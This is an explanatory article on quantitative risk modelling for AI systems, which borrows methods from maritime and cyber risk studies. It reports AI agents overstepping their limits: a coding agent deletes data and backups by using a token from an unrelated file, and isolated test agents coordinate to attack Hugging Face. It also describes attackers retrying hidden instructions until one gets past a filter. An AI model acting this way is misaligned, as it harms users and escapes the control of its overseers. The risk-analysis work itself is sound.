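| Choose indicators | Two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, with 40 tasks each |
| Estimate the effect of AI | Experts judge each factor for AI that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty |
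| Combine the estimates | Repeated sampling gives a distribution of expected annual damage |

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The team took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics.

The benchmarks connect the model to measurable AI capabilities. An expert might consider an AI system that can solve a particular hacking puzzle but nothing harder, then estimate how likely a criminal group using it would be to write working malware. After the experts do this for about five difficulty levels, the team can enter a new AI system's benchmark score into the model without consulting them again. Neither benchmark covers social engineering, so for phishing the experts had to infer a system's skill at deceiving people from its skill at hacking.

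In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. AI that could solve every benchmark task raised the estimates further. AI sometimes raised expected damage mainly by adding attackers, and sometimes mainly by improving their chance of success or increasing the damage they did.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce expected damage. Part of this came from how the estimates were combined. Simulated experts supplied the AI estimates for every scenario except one, and they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities such as damage, the team calculated the mean as

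(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose a baseline runs from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, and the estimate with AI runs from 5 to 20 with a most likely value of 12 (all invented numbers). The most likely value rises, but the mean falls from 23.5 to 12.2 because the upper bound is much lower. If different people supplied the ranges for a company's agent before and after a safeguard, the company could mistake a difference in how widely they set their ranges for an effect of the safeguard.

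The SaferAI team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers and considers the results more useful for setting priorities. The results also apply to attackers with unrestricted access to AI and defenders who don't respond to it, so the increases may be too large for AI systems with effective safeguards.

### The cost of assuming independence

Sampling each factor separately is simple, but it assumes that the errors in the factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues' *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which has authors from SaferAI and the group behind a rival proposal, calls this assumption "rarely justified". An AI system that is better than expected at writing malware will probably also be better than expected at hiding it.

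SaferAI's ransomware model has ten factors. Suppose an analyst knows each one to within a factor of two either way and multiplies them. If the errors are independent, the product is accurate to within a factor of about 9. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, that factor rises to 39, and with a correlation of 0.5 it rises to 171. The spread in a real model would be somewhat smaller because probabilities can't exceed one. Even a modest correlation can therefore make an estimate that looks precise too uncertain to be of much use.

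Assuming independence can also bias the mean. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps in an attack a 10% chance of success, another gives each 50%, and the analyst trusts them equally. The first expert's estimates imply a 0.1% chance that the whole attack succeeds and the second's imply 12.5%, for an average of 6.3%. If the analyst averages the two experts at each step and then multiplies, the result is 2.7%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* avoids this bias by taking all the factors in each round from the same expert. But it leaves out other links between factors, such as the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack if it succeeds more often.

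Estimating every correlation is rarely practical. Five factors have 10 pairs and ten factors have 45, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in the correlations can defeat the purpose of adding them. A simpler option is to run the model twice, once with independent errors and once with strongly correlated ones. If the company would choose the same safeguard either way, it doesn't need to estimate the correlations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes a similar point about using several models, whose estimates of annual damage might differ widely even if the same measure works best in all of them.

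### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network handles dependence more thoroughly. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such networks for judging when the cyber risk from an AI system has become intolerable. SaferAI's scenarios are also Bayesian networks, but simplified ones that link each step of an attack only to the previous step and a benchmark. They can estimate the overall chance of success but not, for instance, how the success of one step changes the chance that another succeeded.

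A fuller network can account for safeguards that tend to fail together, as an invented example shows. Half of the coding agent's customers are careful. Their backups fail 5% of the time and their reviewers miss 10% of destructive commands. The other half are careless, with backups that fail 50% of the time and reviewers who miss 60% of destructive commands. On average, backups fail 27.5% of the time and reviewers miss 35% of the commands. Multiplying these averages gives a 9.6% chance that both safeguards fail, but the true chance is 15% because both kinds of failure are concentrated among the careless customers. A network with a node for customer type, and arrows from it to both safeguards, gives the correct figure.

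Evidence can also update the network's probabilities. If a customer's backup fails a drill, the chance that the customer is careless rises from 50% to 91%. This raises the chance that its reviewers miss a destructive command from 35% to 55%, even though nobody has tested the reviewers.

Expert judgment and data can go into the same node. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as though it came from a small set of observations, with more observations for a more confident expert. If an administrator expects 10% of backups to fail, and that estimate is given the weight of 20 observations, it counts as 2 failures in 20. If backups then fail in 12 of the next 40 drills, the combined estimate is 14 in 60, or 23%.

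The main advantages of a Bayesian network over repeated sampling are that it represents dependence and updates consistently when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks partly because sampling typically needs established historical data, but this seems to overstate the difference. The ferry study and SaferAI both sampled from expert judgments where data were missing, and a Bayesian network needs the same judgments to set the probabilities at its nodes.

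However, a network node with five yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of 32 combinations, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent feedback in which the agent's low error rate makes reviewers careless, which leads customers to give the agent riskier work. Someone also has to keep revising both the diagram and its numbers. For the coding agent, a few nodes for causes that affect several safeguards at once would probably capture most of the benefit.

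### Severity and heavy tails

A harm rate measures how often losses happen, but the company also needs to know how bad they are. Severity can change which safeguard looks best. If a loss in production costs ten times as much as one in a sandbox, requiring approval for production tasks cuts the expected cost by 27%, although it cuts the number of losses by only 16%.

The usual summary is the expected annual cost, which is the harm rate multiplied by the average cost of a loss. It doesn't show how much the cost varies from one loss to another. Consider two hypothetical products, each with 2.5 losses a year. Every loss from the first costs $110,000. For the second, 99 losses in 100 cost $10,000 and the remaining one costs $10 million, which also averages about $110,000. Both have an expected annual cost of about $275,000, but the second has a 2.5% chance each year of a $10 million loss, which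 could bankrupt a small company.

The company is unlikely to see the risk of a large loss in its own records. After ten years and 25 losses, there is still a 78% chance that none was large. The average in the records would then be $10,000, an eleventh of the true figure.

Even with some large losses on record, the average can be hard to estimate. If costs above some threshold follow the generalised Pareto distribution used for near misses, the average amount by which they exceed the threshold is

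σ / (1 − ξ)

With a shape ξ of 0.5, the average is twice the scale σ. At 0.9 it is ten times σ, and at 1 or above there is no finite average. A contract that caps the company's liability keeps the company's own average cost finite, but it doesn't limit customers' losses.

SaferAI's results also have a heavy tail, but it reflects parameter uncertainty rather than how much the damage varies from one attack to the next. When human experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies, a minority of very high estimates pulled the mean expected damage above at least three-quarters of the sampled values.

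The experts' ranges for damage also describe uncertainty about the average attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, and that experts find it hard to account for extreme cases when estimating a mean. It recommends modelling the tail separately and notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

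The coding company can do this by asking the staff who handle claims what share of losses would cost more than $1 million, as well as what a typical loss costs. If they answer 1%, the chance of at least one such loss in a given year is about 2.5% at a rate of 2.5 losses a year. That chance ranges from 0.6% to 5.4% across the interval for the harm rate. If the true share is 3% instead of 1%, the central figure rises to about 7%.

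## Checking whether the model is right

The invented company's model now gives a yearly rate of permanent data losses, with a range around it. That range covers only the uncertainties the analyst put into the model. If the analyst overlooked a common situation, or if the administrators' ratios don't fit real customers, the true rate could easily lie outside that range. To find such errors, the company has to check the model against evidence that wasn't used to build it. The two losses on record can't serve as that evidence, because the company already used them to set p0.

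The company can check the model by comparing its predictions with later events and its simulated mix of tasks with real use. It can also change the model's assumptions to see whether the conclusions hold, and ask a second team to build its own model.

### Predicted and actual accidents at British wind farms

In *Assessing the Validity of Navigation Risk Assessments*, Rawson and Brito compared predictions with later events for offshore wind farms in Britain. They call this a reality check. Before building a wind farm there, a developer must submit an assessment of the danger to shipping. It lists hazards, such as a fishing boat hitting a turbine, and scores the likelihood of each. They found assessments for 26 of 54 projects and could extract the scores from 18 of these.

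They then searched accident databases, lifeboat records and the web for incidents from 2010 to 2019. They found 29 strikes on structures, 21 groundings, 13 near misses and 6 collisions between vessels, for a total of 69. The 38 farms they identified had spent about 272 years in total under construction or in operation.

| Type of accident | Number observed | Predicted rate as a multiple of the observed rate |
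|---|---|---|
| All strikes on structures | 29 | 1.7 to 16.7 |
| Strikes by service vessels | 27 | 1.0 to 10.1 |
| Strikes by fishing boats | 2 | 2.8 to 29.4 |
| Strikes by large commercial ships | 0 | No ratio possible |
| Collisions between vessels | 6 | 3.2 to 33.6 |

The median assessment implied 7 to 67 strikes a year across the 38 farms. The actual average was 2.9.

The assessors predicted accidents best for service vessels, which carry technicians to the turbines and routinely come alongside them. Rawson and Brito suggest this is because the most common type of accident provides the most data. An analyst who predicts common events well may therefore still be far off on rare ones.

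The evidence about the rare accidents is also much weaker. For commercial ships, the assessments implied between 0.3 and 27 strikes over the 272 years. If the expected number was 27, a record of zero would be practically impossible, but if it was 0.3, zero would occur 74% of the time. The record therefore rules out the highest estimate but is consistent with the lowest. For fishing boats, the lowest estimate was 5.5 strikes, and at that rate two or fewer would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

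### Why the predictions were too high

Much of the spread in these ratios comes from the scoring system. A typical score covers a tenfold range, such as once in 10 years to once in 100. Rawson and Brito therefore calculated every prediction three times, using the top, middle and bottom of each score's range. Even the bottom values imply about 50 strikes on structures, compared with the 29 on record. If strikes are independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

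Under-reporting could explain the gap between predicted and recorded strikes. Minor incidents are probably missing from the databases, and Rawson and Brito mention anecdotal evidence of unreported strikes by fishing and recreational boats. The lowest estimate would be right if 42% of all strikes went unrecorded, but the highest would require 94%, which is hard to believe.

Another problem with the data has the opposite effect. The predictions were for farms in operation, but the incident records often didn't show whether a farm was still under construction, and strikes were about three times as likely during construction. Compared with Rawson and Brito's lowest estimate of the strike rate in operation, the predictions were roughly 4 to 36 times too high.

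The assessors may also have inflated the total risk by dividing it among too many hazards. Their lists ranged from 13 hazards to 850. If an assessor gave all 850 the lowest score, and that score meant one accident in 1,000 years, the total would be almost one accident a year. The coding company could make the same mistake by dividing its tasks into hundreds of situations and rounding each tiny risk up. Splitting can also hide risk if a regulator judges each hazard separately and never adds up the risks. Only three of the 26 assessments presented a combined result.

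Two assessments deliberately raised the scores of hazards that the assessors were unsure about. This mixes the estimate with a safety margin, so nobody can later tell which was wrong. Overestimates can also lead to unnecessary safety measures and rejected projects. Rawson and Brito add that nobody routinely audits the assessments after a project gets consent, so the assessors don't find out how well they did.

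Many incident records were anonymous, so Rawson and Brito could compare predicted and recorded accidents only as national averages. They couldn't tell whether the farms with the highest predicted risk had the most accidents. They also couldn't test some of the highest predictions. The assessment for an extension of the Thanet wind farm implied eight strikes a year, and the project failed to get consent because of navigation safety. An AI company that withholds its riskiest features will likewise never learn whether its predictions of harm from them were right.

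### How little one year can show

The wind-farm study had 272 years of exposure because it pooled 38 farms. A single company has much less. Suppose its model predicts exactly two losses a year. If the model is right, the chance of five or more in one year is

P(5 or more) = 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6 + 2⁴/24) = 0.053

If the company rejects the model whenever it sees five or more losses in a year, it will wrongly reject a correct model about one year in 20. That is a common standard, but the test often misses bad models. If the true rate is four losses a year, twice the prediction, the chance of seeing five or more is only 37%. If the true rate is six, the chance is 71%.

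One year of data cannot show that a prediction of two losses a year is too high, because a year with no losses would happen 14% of the time at that rate.

Including uncertainty about the yearly loss rate makes the model even harder to refute. The company's forecast for that rate had a mean of 2.5 losses and a 90% interval of 0.57 to 5.5. Under that forecast, there is a 16% chance of five or more losses in a year, and the chance falls below 5% only for eight or more. A model with a wide enough range could fit almost any result, so one year of losses consistent with the forecast is weak evidence for the model.

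Pooling results across companies tests the models faster than waiting five years for one company to collect more data, and the company's product would change in that time. If 50 companies each predicted two losses a year, they should see about 100 in total, and a true total of 150 would almost certainly stand out. But a pooled test checks only the average, so it could miss the errors if half the models predicted too many losses and half too few.

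### Faster feedback from the parts

The company can learn much sooner whether the model is right by testing its figures for the events that lead up to a loss. The model uses a figure of about 1,000 unauthorised destructive commands a year. Suppose that it also predicts 40 deletions of live customer data, most of which customers recover from backups. The table shows how likely the company is to notice if the true rate is double the predicted one. In each row, the company rejects the prediction if the count reaches a threshold that it would reach no more than about 5% of the time if the model were correct.

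| Quantity (all figures invented) | Predicted count | Count that rejects the prediction | Chance of noticing a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent losses in one year | 2 | 5 | 37% |
| Permanent losses in five years | 10 | 16 | 84% |
| Deletions of live data in three months | 10 | 16 | 84% |
| Destructive commands in one week | 19 | 28 | 97% |

Three months of deletions are as informative about the deletion rate as five years of losses are about the loss rate. The last step, from a deletion to a permanent loss, needs its own test. If the model predicts that 5% of recoveries fail, 200 realistic recovery drills should produce about ten failures, and they would probably reveal a true failure rate of 10%. Without the drills, the predicted loss rate could be wrong by a factor of ten even if the model's other predictions all matched the data.

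Usage logs give the fastest check on whether the simulated mix of tasks matches real use. The company expects 1% of tasks, or about 1,900 a week, to run in production without human approval. If customers grant that access three times as often, the company will see it in the logs within days. It should again compare combinations of circumstances instead of separate totals for each circumstance.

Maritime risk assessment offers a precedent for checking a model at a step before the accident. In *A Method for Assessing a Causation Factor for a Geometrical MDTC Model*, Montewka, Goerlandt and colleagues compared their model of ship encounters in the Gulf of Finland with near-collisions in tracking data before turning to accident records.

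This kind of check needs data that the analyst hasn't already used to adjust the model. That can be a problem in simulations for driverless cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a method that changes how often simulated human drivers make particular errors until the simulated crashes match real crash statistics. This should make the traffic more realistic, but an analyst needs different crash data to check whether it did.

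### Backtesting and forecasts made in advance

Backtesting means giving a model only the data available at some past date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. The company could build its model from January to June data and predict July to December. This takes little work because the data already exists. The weakness is that the analyst knows how the year turned out. Someone who remembers that a forgotten password caused a loss in October will probably include forgotten passwords among the circumstances, even with the October data removed.

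For AI catastrophes, backtesting is mostly impossible because the events haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes, but the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes. Even for past cyberattacks, sources can disagree widely about the damage. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing single components of the model in controlled trials, such as measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the model's estimate.

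Forecasts made before a release avoid the problem of hindsight if the company also writes down in advance what counts as an incident, which period it will score and what result would make it revise the model. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes this precaution, taken before a new monitor was allowed to raise alarms on a working AI agent. The criteria were fixed before anyone read the test data, since "the people deciding are the people who built it", and the people who build a risk model usually judge it too.

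In a published test, OpenAI scored its forecasts of GPT-5.4's failure rates against real use. Williams and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses in advance. The scores did not support the first, that replay would be more accurate than the previous model's rates. The second, that replay would be more accurate than estimates based on deliberately difficult prompts, held for six of nine behaviours, and the overall result was only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.047).

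Comparing a model's predictions with a simple forecast is more useful than correlating them with actual rates. The same work reports a more impressive-looking correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates over three releases, but some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so copying the previous model's rates would probably also give a high correlation. For the coding company, the simple forecast is that next year's rate will equal this year's, and a model that can't beat it isn't worth maintaining.

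The choice of score matters too. If a forecast of 1 turns into 3, it is wrong by the same factor as a forecast of 100 that turns into 300. The first error could easily be chance, since a true average of 1 gives three or more events 8% of the time. The second could not. Williams and colleagues therefore used a score based on the probability that the forecast gave to the actual count. For a Poisson forecast with mean μ and an actual count of k, it is

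score = −ln P(k) = μ − k ln μ + ln k!

where a lower score is better. Suppose the model predicts ten deletions, last year's figure was 20, and the company sees 12. The model scores 2.4 and the simple forecast 4.0. A forecast with an enormous range also scores badly, because it gives little probability to any particular count.

### Incidents the model has never seen

A company can predict every failure on its list correctly and still suffer one that isn't on it. OpenAI's third hypothesis covered this by stating that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers' audit after release found none. However, the evidence that such an audit can find new behaviours is thin, because it rests on one fairly common example, the calculator trick, which the researchers found by applying the method to an older release.

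The coding company can test its list by leaving out known incidents and checking whether the list still covers them. Suppose an analyst had built the model in March 2026, after the DataTalks.Club deletion. The analyst should then have known to ask whether an agent can delete the backups as well as the database. That question would have covered the loss of PocketOS's backups in April. But if the model treated staging tasks as isolated from live data, it would not have included the agent's route to those backups, which was a token in an unrelated file.

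Collecting more incidents won't necessarily fix such a gap. *RiskLens* (2026), which uses past incidents to assess new AI products, points out that a repository can grow while its records still omit an important circumstance. After each surprising incident, the company should check whether the model could represent it, as well as whether the estimated rate was right.

Randomly chosen test cases are too easy for checking the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a test on 7,725 harmful prompts, with 25 wordings of each of 309 requests. The researchers estimated risk from a random 30% of the prompts and reliably predicted the worst-case risk for the other 70%. Because the split was random, nearly every request probably had wordings in both groups. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but holding out whole requests, or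 whole types of harm, would be a harder test.

Expert reviewers can catch some errors before any outcomes are known. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which the SaferAI team planted false estimates in a risk model and gave it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to three of them. The team concluded that its review process works, at least for cyber risk. But the test had only one reviewer, and an expert who spots implausible estimates may still accept wrong ones that look plausible.

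### When analysts disagree

Two teams can compare their models long before there are enough accidents to test either. Their estimates can differ widely. For the Thanet extension, one of the two consultancies mentioned earlier predicted a 50% rise in collision risk and the other predicted 2.2%.

Rawson and Brito note that such figures depend on the size of the study area, because a larger area has more collisions to begin with and so a smaller percentage increase. They also found that assessors used the same kinds of model with different assumptions. Outsiders have trouble checking these assumptions because consultancies often keep their methods secret. Accident records would also be slow to show whether a model is right. Suppose an area averaged one collision every 20 years before a wind farm was built. The chance of no collisions in the ten years afterwards would be 61% if the rate stayed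 the same and 47% if it rose by 50%.

Academic models don't agree much better. In 2014 Goerlandt and Kujala applied three published collision models to the same shipping lanes in the Gulf of Finland. One simulated the traffic, and the other two searched tracking data using different zones around each ship. *Risk Assessment and Management for Maritime SAR and Oil Spill Response* (Goerlandt, Goncharov and Sormunen, 2014) reports that each model ranked different areas as the most dangerous. A fourth model, from an oil-spill study, didn't match the others either. The researchers blamed the weak evidence behind each definition of an encounter and dropped their plan to map where oil spills were likely.

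This complicates the National Research Council's view that the rankings in the Prince William Sound study deserved more trust than its absolute numbers. Rankings are safer than absolute rates only when an error affects every option equally and so cancels out, but the definition of an encounter affects some places more than others. A wide zone around each ship adds many encounters in a narrow channel and few in open water, so it can change the ranking.

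### When agreement means little

The Prince William Sound team had three models: a fault-tree analysis (which traces accidents back to their causes), the traffic simulation, and a risk model called MARCS. The models' results agreed to within a factor of about three, but the National Research Council found this agreement "more apparent than real" because they shared many inputs and conditions. If the shared data on, say, engine failures was wrong, all three results would be wrong.

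An AI company could easily make the same mistake. OpenAI's replay underestimated the rate of the calculator trick by a factor of 21. If three teams had taken their incident rates from that replay, their estimates could have agreed closely and all been 21 times too low.

Agreement between two methods can mislead even when they use different data. Sheahan and Carroll ranked AI models by how often they misbehaved in replayed public conversations. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to test for serious misbehaviour. The rankings put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. This might mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, which is that common minor failures dominate both rankings. If so, neither ranking would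 be good evidence about rare, serious harm.

The coding company could run its own check by giving two small teams the same definition of a harm event and the same task logs. The teams would choose their situations separately, question different experts and estimate the incident rate in different ways, one by replay and the other by a random audit. Each team would submit its results before seeing the other's.

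The teams should compare the parts of their models as well as the totals. Suppose one team estimates 1,000 destructive commands a year, each with a 0.2% chance of loss, and the other estimates 250, each with a 0.8% chance. Both predict two losses a year, although they disagree fourfold on both the number of commands and the chance of loss. A larger audit could show within weeks which command count is more accurate.

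Jackson and colleagues suggest combining several models, as weather forecasters do, and giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Weather forecasters can check their models every day, but the company has too few losses to show which models predict best, so it would have to base the weights on commands, deletions and failed drills.

### Changing the assumptions

The last check needs no new data. The company changes an assumption, runs the model again and sees whether the results still support the same decision. Shipping analysts have often neglected this check. The National Research Council found only one such analysis in the Prince William Sound study. Goerlandt and Montewka (2015), in *Maritime transportation risk analysis*, reviewed 58 applications from 1970 to 2014 and found that very few dealt with uncertainty systematically.

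Changing one number at a time is a start, but changes to the model's structure can matter more. For example, the effect of removing human approval may differ between sandboxes and production:

| Effect of removing approval (invented figures) | Fall in losses if all production tasks need approval | Fall in losses if all sandbox tasks need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies risk by 5 everywhere | 16% | 24% |
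| Doubles risk in sandboxes, multiplies it by 15 in production | 47% | 5% |

The ranking of the two safeguards reverses, even if the company has enough reviewers for either. A manager who relied on the ranking because the absolute rate was uncertain would have chosen the worse safeguard. The company should therefore settle this question with its experts before working further on, for example, the exact number of sandbox tasks.

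Researchers in Finland developed a way to set such priorities, which Goerlandt and colleagues describe for a model of collisions involving passenger ferries. The analyst rates how much each part of the model affects the result, how weak its evidence is and which way it is probably wrong. The ferry model left out part of the striking ship's bow that would absorb some of the impact, so it probably exaggerated the damage. For the coding agent, the approval ratio has a large effect on the result and rests on weak evidence. The recovery drills are announced, which probably makes losses look too rare.

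A conclusion that holds in every version of the model can still be wrong if all the versions share a mistake, and it can also go out of date. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and revising the model when that evidence changes, instead of waiting for an annual review. The company could decide in advance to revise the model after a new version of the agent, a doubling in the share of production tasks without approval, or a run of failed recovery drills.

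## Where AI systems differ from ships

Several assumptions that worked fairly well for tankers are much weaker for AI systems. Each affects a particular step of the risk model, and most of the problems can be at least partly fixed.

### Systems that change within months

A tanker may stay in service for 20 years, but a coding agent can get a new model, new tools and new kinds of work within a few months. Suppose an update halves the invented agent's rate of unauthorised destructive commands, from one per 10,000 tasks to one per 20,000. Customers come to trust the agent and give it riskier work, but still assign it 10 million tasks a year.

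| Situation (all figures invented) | Tasks before | Tasks after | Incidents after | Expected losses before | Expected losses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, with human approval | 6,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 200 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Sandbox, without approval | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 150 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Production, with human approval | 900,000 | 2,000,000 | 100 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Production, without approval | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.41 | 2.04 |
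| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 500 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Expected losses rise by about 60%, even though the agent now issues half as many destructive commands. If the company made its forecast by halving last year's loss rate, it would expect one loss a year, and it would have only about a 40% chance of discovering the mistake from the first year's losses.

The best fix is to update each part of the model separately, as fast as its data allow. The company could measure the new mix of tasks from usage logs within days, but measuring the new incident rate would take longer. If monitoring caught every incident, the company would see about 38 in four weeks, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 40%. Only about four of those would come from tasks run in production without approval, where most of the expected losses now are, so the company would need to replay extra tasks from that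 situation.

Analysts often deal with changing data by giving older records less weight, but this works only for common events. Suppose an AI company releases a new version every three months and halves the weight of all earlier data each time. With two losses a year, it never has the equivalent of more than one loss to work with, whereas with 1,000 incidents a year it has the equivalent of 500.

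Jackson and colleagues describe most current AI risk models as snapshots, with one likely attack path and one assumed set of defences. An analyst could build change into the model, for example by simulating attackers and defenders who respond to each other, but would then have to estimate many more numbers. A company with two losses on record is probably better off with a simple model that it updates often.

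A test result can go out of date even when the model stays the same. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts or less effective tools than later users will. The company should therefore measure the incident rate again when the model gets a new tool, such as direct access to cloud storage.

### Copies that fail together

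Two tankers usually have different crews and engines, but thousands of copies of a coding agent run the same model, so a flaw in one update can affect all of them on the same day. Insurers call this accumulation risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) predicts that agents trained on overlapping data will converge on similar strategies even without communicating.

Two hypothetical products each cause two harms a year on average. The first causes them independently, while the second causes them in batches of ten, with one batch every five years on average.

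| | Independent harms | Batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average harms a year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a year with no harm | 14% | 82% |
| Chance of five years with no harm | 0.005% | 37% |
| Chance of ten or more harms in a year | 0.005% | 18% |

The second product will usually have a clean record, but that is weak evidence of its safety. If harms are independent, a year with none puts an upper limit of about three a year on the true rate. If they come in batches of ten, the same limit applies to the number of batches, so a clean year is compatible with a true rate of 30 harms a year.

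The repair is to count batches and estimate their size separately. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use a standard insurance model for this, the compound Poisson process:

total harm in a year = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of batches, which follows a Poisson distribution, and each Z is the size of one batch. If batches arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the yearly total has a mean of λ × E[Z] and a variance of λ × E[Z²], where E means the average. The variance is 2 for the independent harms, a standard deviation of about 1.4 harms a year, and 20 for the batches, a standard deviation of about 4.5.

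A company with two losses on record can't estimate batch sizes from experience, but it can limit them by releasing each update to a tenth of its customers first. A flaw that would have caused ten losses should then cause about one, provided it shows up before the wider release. Touzet and colleagues suggest modelling linked failures across agents with copulas, functions that join separate probability distributions according to a chosen pattern of dependence. The analyst still has to choose the pattern, and the company has seen hardly any of the joint failures that would reveal it.

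Using several different models might also help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that a single provider's model families can fail in different ways, which limits how much fails at once. But in simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. It is unclear whether this holds outside trading.

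*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations exaggerate the models' shared flaws, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers between 30% and 70% for a series of coin tosses, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any measure of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models.

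For the coding agent, a more useful test is to run two models on the same tasks and count how often both issue a destructive command. This test also matters if an AI reviewer replaces the human one, because a reviewer built on the agent's model may approve a command for the same reason the agent issued it.

### Agents that influence one another

Copies can also fail together because one changes what the others do. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents it had meant to isolate from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared system for installing software. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation.

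Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Identical copies might each have been likely to attack anyway, so that share alone doesn't prove that the agents influenced one another. The messages are better evidence of influence, because agents assigned work to others and hundreds switched to the attack after one posted a method that worked. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the group.

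The 90% figure is not an estimate for ordinary deployed agents, because the 1,200 agents were a small share of those running and many had received tasks that were impossible due to errors in the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the main model involved was an internal prototype the company did not intend to release. But the incident shows that an analyst can't assume copies are independent just because their operator meant to isolate them.

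This makes incident rates measured on one agent at a time less reliable. Evaluators still do most of their testing that way, according to Ziosi and colleagues. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) examines whether a group of agents can exceed an institution's risk limit even when each agent looks acceptable alone. To find out, the coding company would have to test groups. Its description of a situation should also include whether agents share storage or software through which they could communicate. Group tests are expensive because a run with 1,000 interacting agents is closer to one observation than to 1,000.

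### Attackers who adapt to safeguards

In the maritime formula, the chance that an incident leads to an accident is a fixed number for each situation. This is reasonable for ice, because where it drifts doesn't depend on how many tugs a tanker has. It is less reasonable for AI systems, because an attacker may well look for the least protected customer.

Suppose the coding company installs a filter that blocks 90% of malicious instructions hidden in files the agent reads. An attacker who tries 20 different versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. The attacker can then reuse that version, raising the success rate from 10% to nearly 100% until the company notices. An estimate based on the first attempts would therefore be far too low for the later ones. Touzet and colleagues make a similar point about phishing, where attackers use their first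 hundred failures to design the next attempt.

An assessment can change the risk it describes. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a terrorist who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. If the terrorist avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, the attacks ranked most likely will not happen. If the terrorist instead picks whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, ranking any attack first will lead the terrorist to attempt it.

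Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do research of their own. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill one million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends spending everything on defending against it. Their figures give the following expected deaths:

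| What the attacker can find out first | Defend only against B | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, the attacker switches to A whenever research shows that B would fail. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% are correct, but they lead to the wrong defence because the attacker later learns more.

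Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which considers a set of possible probabilities and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that option is defending against both plans, with at most 144,000 expected deaths instead of 342,000. However, if the attacker learns nothing, this choice doubles expected deaths. The answer also depends on which probabilities the analyst includes.

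He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, apply this caution only to people who might try to defeat the system, for whom they use reasonable worst cases. They use ordinary probability distributions for things like weather, which don't respond to the system. The coding company could likewise use worst cases for hidden instructions and keep its measured rates for accidental deletions.

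Merrick, of the Prince William Sound team, later studied adaptive attackers. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compares ways of modelling attempts to smuggle radioactive material in shipping containers. Merrick and Parnell found that experts struggle to judge directly what an attacker will do, particularly once the attacker adapts to new defences. Methods based on game theory split that judgment into parts and show how each defence shifts the risk elsewhere.

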